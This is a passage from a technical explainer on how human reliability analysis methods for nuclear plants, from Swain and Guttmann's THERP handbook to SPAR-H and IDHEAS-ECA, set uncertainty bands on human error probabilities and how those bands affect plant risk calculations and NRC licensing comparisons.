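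The type of task can matter as much as the size of the HEP. For an HEP of .003, the band is .001 to .01 for a calibration and .0003 to .03 for raising the reactor's power, though both tasks are routine. Swain and Guttmann also gave several tasks in the handbook narrower bounds than these guidelines suggest, and told users to choose wider bounds where a situation called for them.

Because the error factor changes in steps, raising an HEP estimate slightly can lower its upper bound. An HEP of .0009 has an upper bound of .009, but an HEP of .0011 has an upper bound of only .0033, almost two-thirds lower. The work itself does not change so sharply at .001, which is a good reason to treat the guidelines as rules of thumb.

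The floor of .00005 also distorts small estimates. Swain and Guttmann based it on weapons production data, in which the lowest HEP was somewhat lower and belonged to a very small action, such as leaving a component off a circuit board. They set the floor a little higher because the tasks in the handbook are larger. For an HEP of .0001, dividing by 10 would give a lower bound of .00001, but the floor raises it to .00005, while the upper bound stays at .001. The range then extends a factor of 2 below the estimate and a factor of 10 above it. A lognormal with its 5th and 95th percentiles at those bounds has a median of .00022, more than twice the original estimate.

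### Evidence for the band under severe stress

The last row of the guidelines covers accidents that had no records, because a large loss of cooling water had never happened at a nuclear plant. Swain and Guttmann therefore used military evidence. S. L. A. Marshall had interviewed American infantry after fighting in the Second World War and found that, on average, no more than 15% of the men had fired a weapon at the enemy during an engagement. The figure was 25% in the best companies, although at least 80% could have fired. Swain and Guttmann interpreted this as an effectiveness of about 30%.

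They also listed reasons to distrust the comparison. Soldiers see that their lives are in danger, which is rarely true of reactor operators, and many suffer from accumulated fatigue. On the other hand, armies train people mainly for emergencies, while operators spend little of their training on emergencies.

For the HEPs themselves, Swain and Guttmann relied on two other bodies of work. Ronan's 1953 study collected accounts from B-50 bomber crews who had survived in-flight emergencies, so it could not include crews killed by their own errors. Berkun and colleagues ran experiments in the early 1960s on soldiers who believed they were in real danger or had put others in danger. These soldiers were at least frightened, unlike most people in laboratory studies of stress. Swain and Guttmann accepted that such emergencies might be only marginally related to a reactor accident.

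The band from .03 to .75 has a ratio of 25, equivalent to an EF of 5 around a median of .15. It is narrower than the 100:1 band for raising the power on an ordinary day, although far less was known about severe accidents. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, so an HEP with a median of .15 can be at most 6.7 times its median. An analyst may therefore give a large HEP a moderate EF while knowing very little about the task, and comparing EFs across HEPs of different sizes is a poor way to judge which task the analyst understands better.

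### Stress and the width of the band

For less extreme conditions, Swain and Guttmann multiplied the HEP and both bounds by the same number. On the log scale, this moves the whole distribution upwards without changing its width.

This treats the multiplier as exact. The draft acknowledges that no objective data existed for the effect of moderately high stress, and that its multipliers of 2 and 5 rested on judgment. If the multiplier of 2 might itself be wrong by a factor of 2 either way, its uncertainty adds to that of an original HEP with an EF of 3:

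σ = √(0.668² + 0.421²) = 0.79

That corresponds to an EF of 3.7, compared with 3 if the multiplier is exact.

Swain and Guttmann also expected stress to make people differ more. They wrote that in an unusual event requiring a quick response, some operators stay calm while others freeze or panic. They thought an operator's reaction would depend on emotional stability, recent practice and how directly the displays show what to do. This suggests a wider band under stress, but multiplication leaves the error factor unchanged.

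The draft therefore gives two uncertainty bands for the same situation. It recommends assuming moderately high stress in events that shut down the reactor and turbine. For a step-by-step task with a nominal HEP of .003, the stress multiplier gives .006 with a band from .002 to .02. The general guidelines for nonroutine work that could shut down the plant, applied to the same .006, give a band from .0012 to .06, with an upper bound three times as high. An analyst could defend either band, and the choice would affect any calculation that uses the whole distribution.

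### The final handbook of 1983

The final handbook kept the draft's purpose, which Swain and Guttmann describe as giving qualified analysts the methods, models and HEPs to assess errors that affect a plant's safety systems. Bell and Swain's worked problems show how the rules for choosing an EF had changed.

| Task and HEP | Draft, 1980 | Final, 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine, HEP below .001 | ÷ 10 and × 10 | EF = 10 |
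| Routine, HEP from .001 to .01 | ÷ 3 and × 3 | EF = 3 |
| Routine, HEP above .01 | ÷ 5 and × 2 to × 5 | EF = 5 |
| Step-by-step in nonroutine circumstances, HEP of .001 or more | ÷ 5 and × 10 | EF = 5 |

Stress now widens the uncertainty band as well as raising the HEP. In one of the problems, a technician readjusts electronic equipment after the reactor has shut down unexpectedly. One step has a nominal HEP of .001 (EF = 3). Bell and Swain double the HEP to .002 and raise the EF to 5, so the band runs from .0004 to .01. Doubling the old band would have given .0006 to .006. An analyst would get the same change in EF by treating the stress multiplier as uncertain by a factor of about 3.2, which seems more realistic than treating it as exact.

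The final handbook also gives explicit HEPs for failures to follow plant policy, which the draft's wide bands had partly been meant to cover. The nominal probability that somebody does not use the written procedure at all is .05, with a band from .01 to .25. For improper use of a checklist, such as ticking off all the steps at the end, it is .5, with a band from .1 to 1.0. An EF of 5 would put that upper bound at 2.5, so Bell and Swain cap it at 1. They tell analysts to use .5 only if they know nothing else about the plant, and to raise or lower it once they have seen how well managers enforce the rules. In principle, the remaining HEPs should then need narrower bands, because analysts can now learn from a plant visit some of what the bands had to allow for. The EF for an ordinary omission from a written procedure nevertheless stayed at 3.

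The draft's lower limit seems to no longer apply. Bell and Swain assign a probability of .0001, with a band from .00001 to .001, to a new operator freezing and doing nothing during a loss of all electrical power. They call this a token probability, which suggests that neither the probability nor its band rests on much evidence.

The widest error factors are in a new model of diagnosis, the step in which a crew works out what has gone wrong. The model gives the probability that the crew has not reached the right diagnosis a certain time after the first compelling sign of trouble. Unlike most entries in the handbook, it describes the control room staff as a group. The median probability falls from .1 (EF 10) after 10 minutes to .001 (EF 10) after 30 minutes and .0001 (EF 30) after an hour.

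After an hour, the band runs from about .000003 to .003 and the mean is .00085. With the same median and an EF of 10 instead of 30, the mean would be .00027. A risk analyst who enters the mean for diagnosis is therefore using a number that depends mostly on the width of the band. Using 30 instead of 10 triples the calculated probability that a crew misses the diagnosis, and no count of real crews in real accidents supports either EF. Bell and Swain acknowledge that there was relatively little information on errors of interpretation and decision-making. That is a good reason for a wide band, but it also makes the mean hard to defend as a best estimate, because the mean is sensitive to the width.

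### Judgment in place of counts

Most of the handbook's HEPs are extrapolated from tasks in other settings that resemble plant work. Bell and Swain defend this by arguing that a task may involve the same cues, interpretations, responses and responsibilities in both places, with only the name of the facility different. Their argument is stronger for simple actions, such as reading a meter or choosing a labelled switch, than for emergencies, where a crew has to interpret many displays at once and other industries may have no comparable task.

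They also describe the width of each band as an allowance for the uncertainty that remains after the handbook gives separate HEPs for different conditions. In principle, an entry that specifies more conditions should have a smaller EF. Grouping controls by function lowers the HEP for choosing the wrong one from .003 to .001, but the EF is 3 in both cases, evidently because the judgments behind the widths were too coarse to distinguish them.

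Bell and Swain state that the bounds are not statistical confidence limits. A confidence limit is calculated from a count of errors and opportunities by a fixed rule, so two statisticians using the same data and rule get the same answer. Swain and Guttmann based their bounds on their experience of many plants and tasks. Another expert could reasonably have chosen 5 where they chose 3, and repeating the calculation would not settle which was better.

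In 1980, Swain and Guttmann told users to replace the bounds with better estimates of the distribution if they had any, and otherwise to rely on the judgments in the handbook or their own. Three years later, Bell and Swain expected the need for judgment to decline considerably. The NRC was planning a data bank on human performance, and researchers had begun to collect error rates from realistic simulator exercises for control-room tasks and from maintenance work elsewhere in the plant.

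## How later methods express the uncertainty

In 1987 the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory added equipment failures to the plan for the data bank, then built it as NUCLARR, a computerised library of failure and error rates for nuclear plants. In *INTENT*, Gertman, Blackman and colleagues (1992) searched NUCLARR for errors that start with a bad decision, such as a crew choosing to work outside a procedure, and found no rates for them.

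Embrey, Humphreys and colleagues (1984) explained in *SLIM-MAUD* why records of human errors are scarce. People leave many errors unreported because they expect to be blamed. An observer can also see that someone failed to open a valve, but not whether they misunderstood which valve to open or misread the situation. Most developers of later HRA methods therefore still had to set the width of their uncertainty bands without counts of errors. Some asked judges, some used published research, and some used a formula.

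### Asking judges for the bounds

In Embrey and colleagues' Success Likelihood Index Methodology (SLIM), judges first pick the PSFs that matter for a task, weight each one by importance, and rate how good it is on a scale from 0 to 100. The index is the weighted average of the ratings. In one example, an operator has to diagnose the failure of an emergency feedwater pump and step in by hand. The information on the control panel is good, but training is poor and time is short, and the index comes to 46.5.

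Converting the index to a probability requires two reference tasks with known HEPs. Suppose the judges give an index of 80 to a task with an HEP of .001 and an index of 20 to a task with an HEP of .01. A straight line through the logarithms of the two success probabilities, plotted against the index, gives an HEP of .006 for the pump.

The judges can also supply a range around the .006. They mark bounds on a logarithmic scale that runs down to one in ten million, and the suggested question is which bounds they are 95% certain contain the true HEP. THERP's EF describes a 90% band, so a judge whose 95% bounds lie a factor of 10 above and below the estimate has given the equivalent of an EF of 6.9. An analyst who enters 10 makes the band too wide.

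If the judges work separately, the analyst can instead calculate confidence limits from the spread of their estimates. These limits measure how much the judges disagree. Judges who all learned from the same handbook may agree closely and all be wrong.

The bounds can also come from the reference tasks, if those have bounds. Suppose both have an EF of 3. Repeating the calculation with their upper bounds, .003 and .03, gives .018 for the pump, and their lower bounds give .002. The pump diagnosis then also has an EF of 3, regardless of how well the judges think they understand it.

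When judges give separate bounds, Embrey and colleagues combine them by taking geometric means, which can hide a serious disagreement. If one judge estimates .001 and another estimates .1, each with bounds a factor of 3 on either side, the combined estimate is .01 with bounds of .0033 and .03. Neither judge's estimate lies within those bounds.

None of these ranges includes the uncertainty in converting the index to a probability. Embrey and colleagues use the logarithm of the success probability in their worked example, but they tested the method by plotting the index against the logarithm of the failure probability. A straight line on the failure probability scale gives .0036 for the pump instead of .006.

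### Imagining the best and worst conditions

Gertman and colleagues developed INTENT to fill the gap they had found in NUCLARR. They listed 20 errors of intention, drawing partly on more than 250 incident reports from nuclear plants. Each of seven human factors specialists then estimated two HEPs for each error, first assuming that every relevant PSF was at its best and then that every one was severely degraded. Gertman and colleagues combined the specialists' estimates into one pair of bounds per error and treated these as the 5th and 95th percentiles of a lognormal.

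The resulting error factors run from about 2 to 35. The probability range for bypassing a procedure when the consequences could be catastrophic is .00006 to .075. For errors caused by insufficient resources or instruments, it is .074 to .24, so the specialists thought such errors likely even in a well-run plant.

This band describes how much conditions can change the HEP, and the analyst uses knowledge of the plant to pick a point inside it. The analyst rates 11 PSFs from 1 to 5, and fixed weights turn the ratings into a score between 100 and 500. Gertman and colleagues assume that plants are spread evenly over those scores, so a plant that scores 257 is worse than 61% of plants and gets the HEP at the 61st percentile of the lognormal. In their example, staff devise their own formulas instead of using the ones in the procedures. The band for this error is .0016 to .047, and the plant's HEP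 is .011.

INTENT gives no range around the .011. Putting the original EF of about 5 back around it would count the plant's conditions twice, as can happen with THERP's bands. INTENT also does not represent the specialists' ignorance of the true rates, which the NRC considered the larger problem in THERP.

Two of its assumptions are also hard to accept. The first is that the worst conditions the specialists could conceive are a 95th percentile, which implies that one plant in twenty is worse still. The second is that scores are spread evenly, when a weighted average of 11 ratings tends towards the middle. If every rating were equally likely and independent of the others, and the weights were equal, 90% of plants would score between about 230 and 370. With the home-made formulas, those scores give HEPs from .005 to .014, a factor of only 1.6 either side of the median. Real ratings probably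 rise and fall together, since a badly managed plant tends to be bad at several things, so the true spread should lie between this narrow range and the even spread.

### A whole distribution from a group of experts

A Technique for Human Event Analysis (ATHEANA), which NRC staff developed, uses no standard width or shape for its uncertainty distributions. Analysts first search for the circumstances in an accident that would push a crew towards an unsafe action. They then bring together plant trainers, operations staff and specialists in risk and human reliability. Jain (2004), in *Status Report for the ACRS Joint Subcommittees*, describes how a facilitator asks them for experience and information relevant to the chance of failure, rather than simply asking for their opinion of the probability. The group then combines this into one consensus distribution.

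The width can therefore reflect what the experts know about the particular case. The distribution can be narrow if the trainers have watched many crews handle a similar scenario, or very wide if nobody has seen anything like it. It can also have two peaks, which a lognormal cannot represent, for example if everyone agrees that the crew will almost certainly succeed unless one gauge misleads them.

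The drawback of a consensus distribution is that another group might produce a different one, and the consensus doesn't show how different. A confident trainer can also persuade the others to narrow it. Averaging the members' separate distributions would preserve their disagreement. For SLIM's two judges at .001 and .1, an equal mixture of their lognormals has a band from about .0004 to .24, compared with .0033 to .03 from the geometric means.

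### HEART's ranges for types of task

J. C. Williams drew on published human factors research for his Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) of 1986. An analyst matches the job to one of a small set of generic tasks, each with a nominal HEP and a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The last column of the table gives the EF of a lognormal fitted to that range.

| Generic task | Nominal HEP | Range | Equivalent EF |
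|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar task done at speed, with no real idea of the consequences | .55 | .35 to .97 | 1.7 |
| Complex task needing a high level of comprehension and skill | .16 | .12 to .28 | 1.5 |
| Routine, highly practised, rapid task needing little skill | .02 | .007 to .045 | 2.5 |
| Restoring or shifting a system by following procedures, with some checking | .003 | .0008 to .007 | 3.0 |
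| Completely familiar, well-designed routine task done several times an hour | .0004 | .00008 to .009 | 10.6 |

HEART's ranges widen as errors become rarer, as THERP's do, but they are narrower than THERP's for high HEPs. An EF of 1.5 for complex work is hard to believe for a particular job, because "complex task" covers so many jobs. It makes more sense as the range of typical rates in the studies Williams gathered.

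The analyst then raises the HEP for conditions that promote errors. Each condition has a maximum multiplier, such as 11 for a shortage of time, and the analyst judges what proportion of the full effect applies. A proportion of 0.4 gives a factor of (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1, or 5. For restoring a system when short of time, multiplying the HEP and its bounds by 5 gives an HEP of .015 and a range from .004 to .035.

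That calculation treats the 0.4 as exact. An analyst who would accept anything between 0.2 and 0.6 is using a factor between 3 and 7. If 3 and 7 are the 5th and 95th percentiles, the combined EF rises only from 3.0 to 3.2. Four conditions with equally wide, independent ranges raise it to about 4, so uncertainty in the proportions matters most when several conditions apply to the same task.

### SPAR-H and a width fixed by the mean

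The Standardized Plant Analysis Risk Human Reliability Analysis method (SPAR-H), written for the NRC in 2005, starts from two nominal HEPs, .01 for diagnosis and .001 for action. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) says the .001 comes from error rates for simple actions such as pressing a button or turning a dial. Diagnosis covers all the mental work, even deciding to act. The analyst multiplies each HEP by factors for eight PSFs.

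SPAR-H replaces the lognormal with a beta distribution, which cannot exceed 1 but can look much like a lognormal for small probabilities. Another reason for the choice was that the analyst can specify the distribution from the mean alone. After multiplying a nominal HEP by several factors, the analyst has an estimate but usually no evidence about how wide its uncertainty range should be.

A beta distribution has two parameters, α and β, and its mean is α/(α + β). Fixing the mean leaves one parameter free, and SPAR-H settles it with the constrained noninformative prior, which the statistician Corwin Atwood proposed in 1996. The starting point is the Jeffreys prior, a standard distribution for a probability about which nothing is known, which is a beta with both parameters equal to 0.5. Among all distributions with the required mean, Atwood takes the one that departs least from the Jeffreys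 prior. This is not exactly a beta, so he substitutes the beta with the same mean and variance. For small means α is close to 0.5, and if the mean is m, then

β = α(1 − m) / m

With α = 0.5 and a small mean m, the uncertain HEP is distributed almost exactly like m × Z², where Z is a standard normal quantity. Z lies more than 1.96 from zero 5% of the time, so the 95th percentile is 1.96² × m, or 3.84m. It lies within 0.063 of zero 5% of the time, so the 5th percentile is .0039m. A lognormal with an EF of 10 has a similar 95th percentile, 3.75 times its mean. The table compares the two distributions for a mean of .003.

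| Distribution | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR-H's beta | .000012 | .0014 | .0115 | .020 |
| Lognormal, EF = 10 | .00011 | .0011 | .0113 | .029 |

The upper bounds are almost the same, but the beta's lower bound is about ten times lower. Its ratio of 95th to 5th percentile is nearly 1,000, which a lognormal would need an EF of 31 to match. An analyst who calculated an EF from the beta's two bounds and used it in a lognormal with the same median would get a far higher upper bound than SPAR-H's beta gives.

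The long lower tail comes from the Jeffreys prior, which rises steeply near zero. For a simple action with an HEP of .001, this implies a 5% chance that the true rate is below four in a million, whereas Swain and Guttmann's floor was fifty in a million. But the lower tail adds very little to the mean, so this flaw should rarely affect risk decisions.

The more serious weakness is that the width of the band depends only on the mean. If an analyst arrives at the same HEP for a task that crews have practised in simulators for years and for one that nobody has tried, both tasks get the same band. At a mean of .5 the constrained prior is the Jeffreys prior, with a band from .006 to .994. An analyst who has established that a crew fails about half the time would then be reporting almost total ignorance of its error rate.

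The formula also assumes that the analyst's choices about the PSFs are correct. SPAR-H divides the HEP for diagnosis by 10 if the crew has extra time (up to twice the nominal time and more than 30 minutes). Whaley and colleagues acknowledge that analysts cannot sharply separate nominal, extra and expansive time, and tell them to treat 25 to 30 minutes as nominal even if it is twice what the crew needs. They also warn against counting one influence twice. If a task is slow because it is complex, the analyst should normally penalise either the time or the complexity, not both. Each such choice can change the HEP severalfold, and the beta band is then built around the resulting value.

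The beta distribution is easy to update with counts. If crews make x errors in n trials, the analyst adds x to α and n − x to β. An HEP of .01 has α of about 0.5 and β of about 49.5, so it carries about as much weight as 50 trials. If simulator crews then err once in 20 attempts, the parameters become 1.5 and 68.5 and the mean rises to .021. *A Bayesian method for using simulator data to enhance human error probabilities* includes a case study that updates SPAR-H's HEPs in this way with records from the Halden Reactor Project in Norway.

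### IDHEAS-ECA and the EPRI calculator

The NRC's newest method relies more on counts. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2021), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, sorted human performance data into 27 tables, drawing on reactor operations, simulators, other industries, laboratory experiments and expert judgment. They wrote that many older HRA methods lacked strong data, and that the resulting uncertainties were sometimes large enough to affect the reliability of regulatory decisions.

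IDHEAS-ECA, the version for assessing particular events and plant conditions, uses those tables. The NRC built it around five mental and team functions: detection, understanding, decision-making, action and coordination between teams. It divides the HEP into a probability Pt that the crew runs out of time and a probability Pc that it fails for some other reason in its thinking or actions:

HEP = 1 − (1 − Pt)(1 − Pc)

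For Pt, the analyst gives one distribution for the time available and another for the time needed. If 30 minutes are available and the time needed is normally distributed with a mean of 20 minutes and a standard deviation of 4, Pt is .006. With a standard deviation of 6 minutes, it is .048. As with HCR/ORE, the result is a single probability with no uncertainty band, although in this example the choice of standard deviation changes it almost eightfold.

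The method does include a step for analysing uncertainty, but a reviewer whose comments the NRC published asked why the process diagram and summary left it out. Radziszewski and Sakurahara (2026), in *Quantifying and Reducing HRA Uncertainty in Advanced Reactors*, found that the instructions for this step mostly cover time and do not treat Pc thoroughly. They tried to fill this gap with a simplified model and 21 invented records designed to resemble the NRC's tables. They inferred a distribution for every base probability and multiplier, then calculated the distribution of the HEP.

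In Radziszewski and Sakurahara's three cases, the 95th percentile was between 1.9 and 3.6 times the 5th. They estimate that this ratio could reach 5 to 10 where fewer than three records support a condition. They find the range of 1.9 to 3.6 comparable to the usual error factors of other PRA inputs, but an error factor is the square root of this ratio. Their figures therefore correspond to error factors of 1.4 to 1.9 for the three cases and 2.2 to 3.2 for sparse data.

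Taken literally, the smaller figures would mean that analysts know how often a reactor crew fails at a mental task more precisely than Swain and Guttmann knew how often someone picks the wrong switch. The figures are small partly because of the invented records. The model also assumes that all records for the same condition share one error rate, which is unlikely when the data come from simulators, factories and laboratories together. It also limits every multiplier to between 1 and 5, so even a multiplier with no data has a band from 1.2 to 4.8, an EF of 2. Radziszewski and Sakurahara present the results as preliminary and are repeating the analysis with the full method and the real tables.

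Many U.S. plants use the HRA Calculator, software from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research organisation. It includes several methods, among them THERP. It expresses uncertainty much like the 1983 approach, using a lognormal whose EF depends mainly on the size of the HEP.

### Differences between methods and analysts

Each of these bands takes one method and one analyst's reading of the situation as given. The NRC's *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices* (2006) responded to frequent criticisms that HRA practitioners treat human performance inconsistently and that methods make different assumptions, which can change the results. It compares ten methods and tools, including THERP, SLIM, SPAR-H, ATHEANA and the HRA Calculator, with the practices the agency expects of a competent analysis.

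One of its examples is methods that calculate an HEP only from the time available. The NRC considers such a method inappropriate by itself if the question is what might cause a crew to fail. An analyst could put a careful uncertainty band on the HEP and still not answer that question. No EF, beta distribution or judge's bound accounts for a method being unsuited to the question, because developers set each one within their own method.

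The difference can be large even for an ordinary valve job. Suppose an operator restores more than ten valves from a written list, ticking off each one, and the analyst wants the probability that he leaves out a particular valve. THERP gives .003 (EF = 3). The nearest HEART task is restoring a system by following procedures, with some checking. For SPAR-H, Whaley and colleagues tell analysts to include both diagnosis and action unless they can justify leaving one out. With all PSFs nominal, that gives .01 for diagnosis plus .001 for action. They would accept action alone if the risk model represents diagnosis as a separate event.

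| Method | 5th percentile | 95th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| THERP | .001 | .009 | .0038 |
| HEART, with a lognormal fitted to its range | .0008 | .007 | .0029 |
| SPAR-H, diagnosis and action | .00004 | .04 | .011 |
| SPAR-H, action only | .000004 | .004 | .001 |

The THERP and HEART estimates agree closely, but partly by coincidence, because HEART's figure already includes some checking while THERP's is for the initial omission. If a second person checked the valves and missed one error in ten, THERP's median would fall to .0003, below HEART's lower bound.

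SPAR-H's band for diagnosis and action contains both of the others, but its mean lies above both of their upper bounds. If the task is counted as action only, the mean falls by a factor of 11, to THERP's lower bound. The last two rows of the table describe the same operator, list and valves, and differ only in whether the analyst judged that ticking off a list takes enough thought to count as diagnosis.

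## What the error factors do inside a plant risk calculation

A PRA combines many uncertain probabilities into one accident frequency, so the error factors of its inputs affect both the estimate of that frequency and its uncertainty range.

### Products and sums of uncertain probabilities

Suppose an accident requires three human errors, and the three estimates are independent lognormals. As with two errors, the medians multiply and the variances of the logarithms add. Each σ is proportional to ln(EF), so the error factors combine directly:

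ln(EF of the product) = √[(ln EF₁)² + (ln EF₂)² + (ln EF₃)²]

If each error has an EF of 10, the right-hand side is √3 × 2.303, or 3.99, and the combined EF is exp(3.99), about 54. Multiplying the three upper bounds overstates the combined EF as 1,000, because there is only a 1 in 8,000 chance that all three HEPs lie above their 95th percentiles at once. If each error has a median of .003, the product has a median of about 3 in 100 million and a mean of about 5 in 10 million, 19 times the median.

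When any one of several failures is enough to disable a system, small probabilities add. The mean of the total is the sum of the means, but the median of the total is not the sum of the medians. For example, if 100 independent faults each have a median of .00001 and an EF of 10, their medians sum to .001, but the total has a mean of .0027 and a median of roughly .0025. A few of the faults are likely to be far above their medians, and these outweigh the many that are below.

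### Sampling the whole model

For a real plant, analysts use Monte Carlo simulation. To draw a value from a lognormal, the computer takes a random number z from a standard normal distribution and multiplies the median by EF^(z/1.645). Each set of draws gives one accident frequency. The average of these frequencies estimates the mean, and their 5th and 95th percentiles are the ends of the uncertainty band.

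The mean converges slowly when the bands are wide, because a few very high draws account for much of the average. For the three errors with an EF of 10, the estimated mean still has a standard error of about 19% after 10,000 repetitions.

Bohn, Wheeler and Parry (1988), in *Approaches to Uncertainty Analysis in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, reviewed methods for a PRA of the LaSalle plant in Illinois. They recommended Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each input's distribution into slices of equal probability and draws once from each slice. With 200 repetitions, every HEP gets exactly 10 values above its 95th percentile. Under plain Monte Carlo sampling, that count could easily range from 4 to 16.

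### Why regulators compare means with risk limits

When a U.S. utility asks to change a reactor's licence, the NRC compares the calculated change in risk with numerical guidelines. If the change adds less than one in a million per year to the frequency of core damage, the agency will consider it even if the utility hasn't calculated the plant's total. For an increase between one in a million and one in 100,000, the utility has to show that the total is below one in 10,000. The agency does not normally consider larger increases. The guidelines for a large early release of radioactivity are ten times lower.

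The NRC uses mean values for this comparison because of how it developed the guidelines. Means also suit the purpose because a mean frequency is the expected number of accidents per year, averaged over the analyst's uncertainty, and because analysts can add the means for fires, floods and equipment failures.

An error factor can therefore determine how the NRC treats a request. Suppose a change to the plant creates a new path to core damage. The path requires a fault that occurs once in 50 years, a backup that fails once in 100 such faults, and an operator error with a median HEP of .003. The fault and the backup failure occur together .0002 times a year, so the yearly frequency of core damage from this path is .0002 times the mean HEP.

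| Error factor | Mean HEP | Added core damage frequency, per million years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | .0038 | 0.75 |
| 5 | .0048 | 0.97 |
| 10 | .0080 | 1.6 |
| 30 | .025 | 5.1 |

An EF of 10 instead of 5 moves the change out of the most lenient category, even though the median is the same. This is reasonable, because an analyst who knows less about the error can't rule out a high rate. But it also gives the utility a reason to prefer narrow bands, and a reviewer usually has no count of errors to check them against. The NRC treats its category boundaries as approximate and reviews a request more closely as the results approach them.

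Adding a distribution can also lower the estimate if the original figure was deliberately cautious. El-Shanawany's *Propagating Uncertainty in Phenomenological Analysis into Probabilistic Safety Analysis* gives a hypothetical example in which operators inject nitrogen to keep a gas-cooled reactor shut down after some control rods have stuck. Cautiously assuming they have only 3 hours gives an HEP of .001, and their error then accounts for about half of the system's total failure probability. Spreading the time available over 3 to 24 hours lowers the mean HEP to .00065.

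### Entering a median as if it were a mean

The NRC's *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (2005) asks analysts to use mean values for HEPs, except for deliberately high screening values. THERP gives medians, so an analyst has to multiply them by exp(σ²/2) before entering them. Entering .003 (EF = 10) as a mean understates the probability by a factor of 2.7. For THERP's probability of failing to diagnose an accident within an hour, .0001 (EF = 30), the factor is 8.5. If a path contains three human errors with EF = 10 and all three medians are entered as means, the path's probability is understated by a factor of 19.

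If the software expects a mean, entering the handbook's median of .003 with an EF of 10 produces a median of .0011 and a 95th percentile of .011, when the handbook's upper bound is .03. A Monte Carlo run won't correct this mistake. The opposite mistake is possible with SPAR-H, whose HEPs are means. Entering its .01 for diagnosis as a median with an EF of 10 raises the mean to .027.

### Two errors that rest on one estimate

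Many plants have two or more copies of a safety system, so that one can fail without harm. Suppose technicians restore a valve on each of two copies after maintenance, and the analyst takes the HEP for both valves from the same handbook entry. If that entry is ten times too low, the calculated probability that both valves are left shut is a hundred times too low. Because the two HEPs share a source, they are too high or too low together, which is called the state-of-knowledge correlation. The NRC cites Apostolakis and Kaplan's 1981 article *Pitfalls in Risk Calculations* for it.

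A simple case shows why the link raises the mean. Suppose the shared HEP is either .001 or .009, with equal odds. The chance of both errors is then either .000001 or .000081, which averages .000041. Squaring the mean HEP of .005 gives only .000025.

Let P be the uncertain HEP. If P were known, the chance of both errors would be P², so the analyst needs the mean of P². For any distribution, this equals the square of P's mean plus P's variance. Treating the estimates as independent leaves out the variance. For a lognormal, the calculation takes three steps.

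1. The logarithm of P² is 2X, where X = ln P. It is normal with mean 2μ and standard deviation 2σ.
2. The formula for the mean of a lognormal then gives exp(2μ + 2σ²), or median² × exp(2σ²).
3. Two independent estimates would give median² × exp(σ²), so sharing one estimate multiplies the mean by exp(σ²).

The table applies this to two errors with a median of .003.

| Error factor | Mean if treated as independent | Mean if they share one estimate | Ratio |
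|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | .000014 | .000022 | 1.6 |
| 5 | .000023 | .000061 | 2.6 |
| 10 | .000064 | .00045 | 7.1 |

Correlation between the estimates also widens the uncertainty band. If two errors each have an EF of 10, their product has an EF of 26 when the estimates are independent and 100 when they are fully correlated. If either error alone can cause the failure, the probabilities add, and correlation widens the band without changing the mean.

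Estimates can also be partly linked, for example if two HEPs come from different entries but use the same stress multiplier. If their logarithms have correlation ρ, the mean of their product is exp(ρσ₁σ₂) times what it would be if they were independent. If both have an EF of 10 and the correlation is 0.5, that factor is 2.7. Swain and Guttmann set most of THERP's figures by judgment, so if they were generally optimistic or pessimistic, that probably links entries that look separate.

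How strongly the errors should be linked depends on what the uncertainty band describes. They are not linked if the band reflects differences between operators and different people restore the two valves, but they are fully linked if it reflects ignorance of the true rate. The NRC ranked lack of data above variation in performance as a source of uncertainty, so two uses of the same THERP entry are probably closer to fully linked.

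The correction also depends heavily on the tail of the distribution. About 88% of the .00045 comes from the 5% of the distribution above .03. A log-uniform distribution with the same band gives .00015, a third as much. The NRC advises that the shape of the distribution is typically unimportant to the overall results, as Vesely's test for WASH-1400 also suggested. That advice is much less reliable when two or more errors in a path share a wide estimate.

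### What the guidance requires

A simulation includes the correlation by drawing one value for each shared estimate and using it everywhere the estimate appears. Separate draws make the calculated mean and its uncertainty too low, as the NRC warns in its 2017 guidance on uncertainty. To save time, risk software also discards combinations of failures below a cutoff frequency. Ignoring the correlation can put a combination below that cutoff and so remove it from the results.

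An analyst may leave out the correlation after showing that it does not affect the decision, for example because most of the risk comes from combinations that use each estimate only once. In *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), EPRI prefers to include the correlation for all relevant events and sample until the mean converges. The alternatives are to compare with a similar plant's PRA or review the important combinations, and EPRI acknowledges that both can be difficult.

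The American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society publish the U.S. standard for PRAs. The NRC endorses the standard in *Regulatory Guide 1.200, Revision 3* (2020), its guide to judging whether a PRA is acceptable. The 2009 edition of the standard has three levels of detail, which the NRC's uncertainty guidance interprets as follows.

| Level | Inputs | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
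| I | Single estimates | A range or a discussion in words |
| II | Means for the significant events | Probability distributions for those events |
| III | Means for all events | Probability distributions for all events |

The NRC expects level II to be enough for most applications. An event is significant if it contributes more than 0.5% of the risk, or if the risk would more than double if the event were certain to happen. At every level, the analyst has to determine whether the state-of-knowledge correlation is important.

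The NRC describes a typical uncertainty band for an HEP as a factor of 10 to 100 from the lower bound to the upper, which corresponds to an EF of 3.2 to 10. It also wants the mean HEP to include chance conditions that the risk model leaves out. For example, if extra alarms distract the crew in half of all accidents and raise an HEP from .003 to .03, the mean is .0165. The agency admitted in 2005 that this treatment would usually be more thorough than even recent practice.

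### When one error makes the next more likely

The state-of-knowledge correlation comes from the analyst's limited knowledge of the HEPs, so better data would reduce it. Better data would not remove dependence between people's actions, because a crew that has misread its instruments may make several wrong decisions in a row even if the analyst knows every HEP exactly.

To judge dependence, the NRC tells analysts to look for actions by the same people, close together in time, with the same cues or procedures, or in the same place. For errors before an accident, it expects the probability of a further error after the first to be .01 to .1 under low dependence, .1 to .5 under high dependence and 1 under complete dependence. For the two valves, with a mean HEP of .0080, high dependence puts the chance of both errors between .0008 and .004, compared with .00045 from a shared estimate alone. The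 shared estimate then adds little, because the analyst no longer multiplies it by itself.

### Minimum values for several errors together

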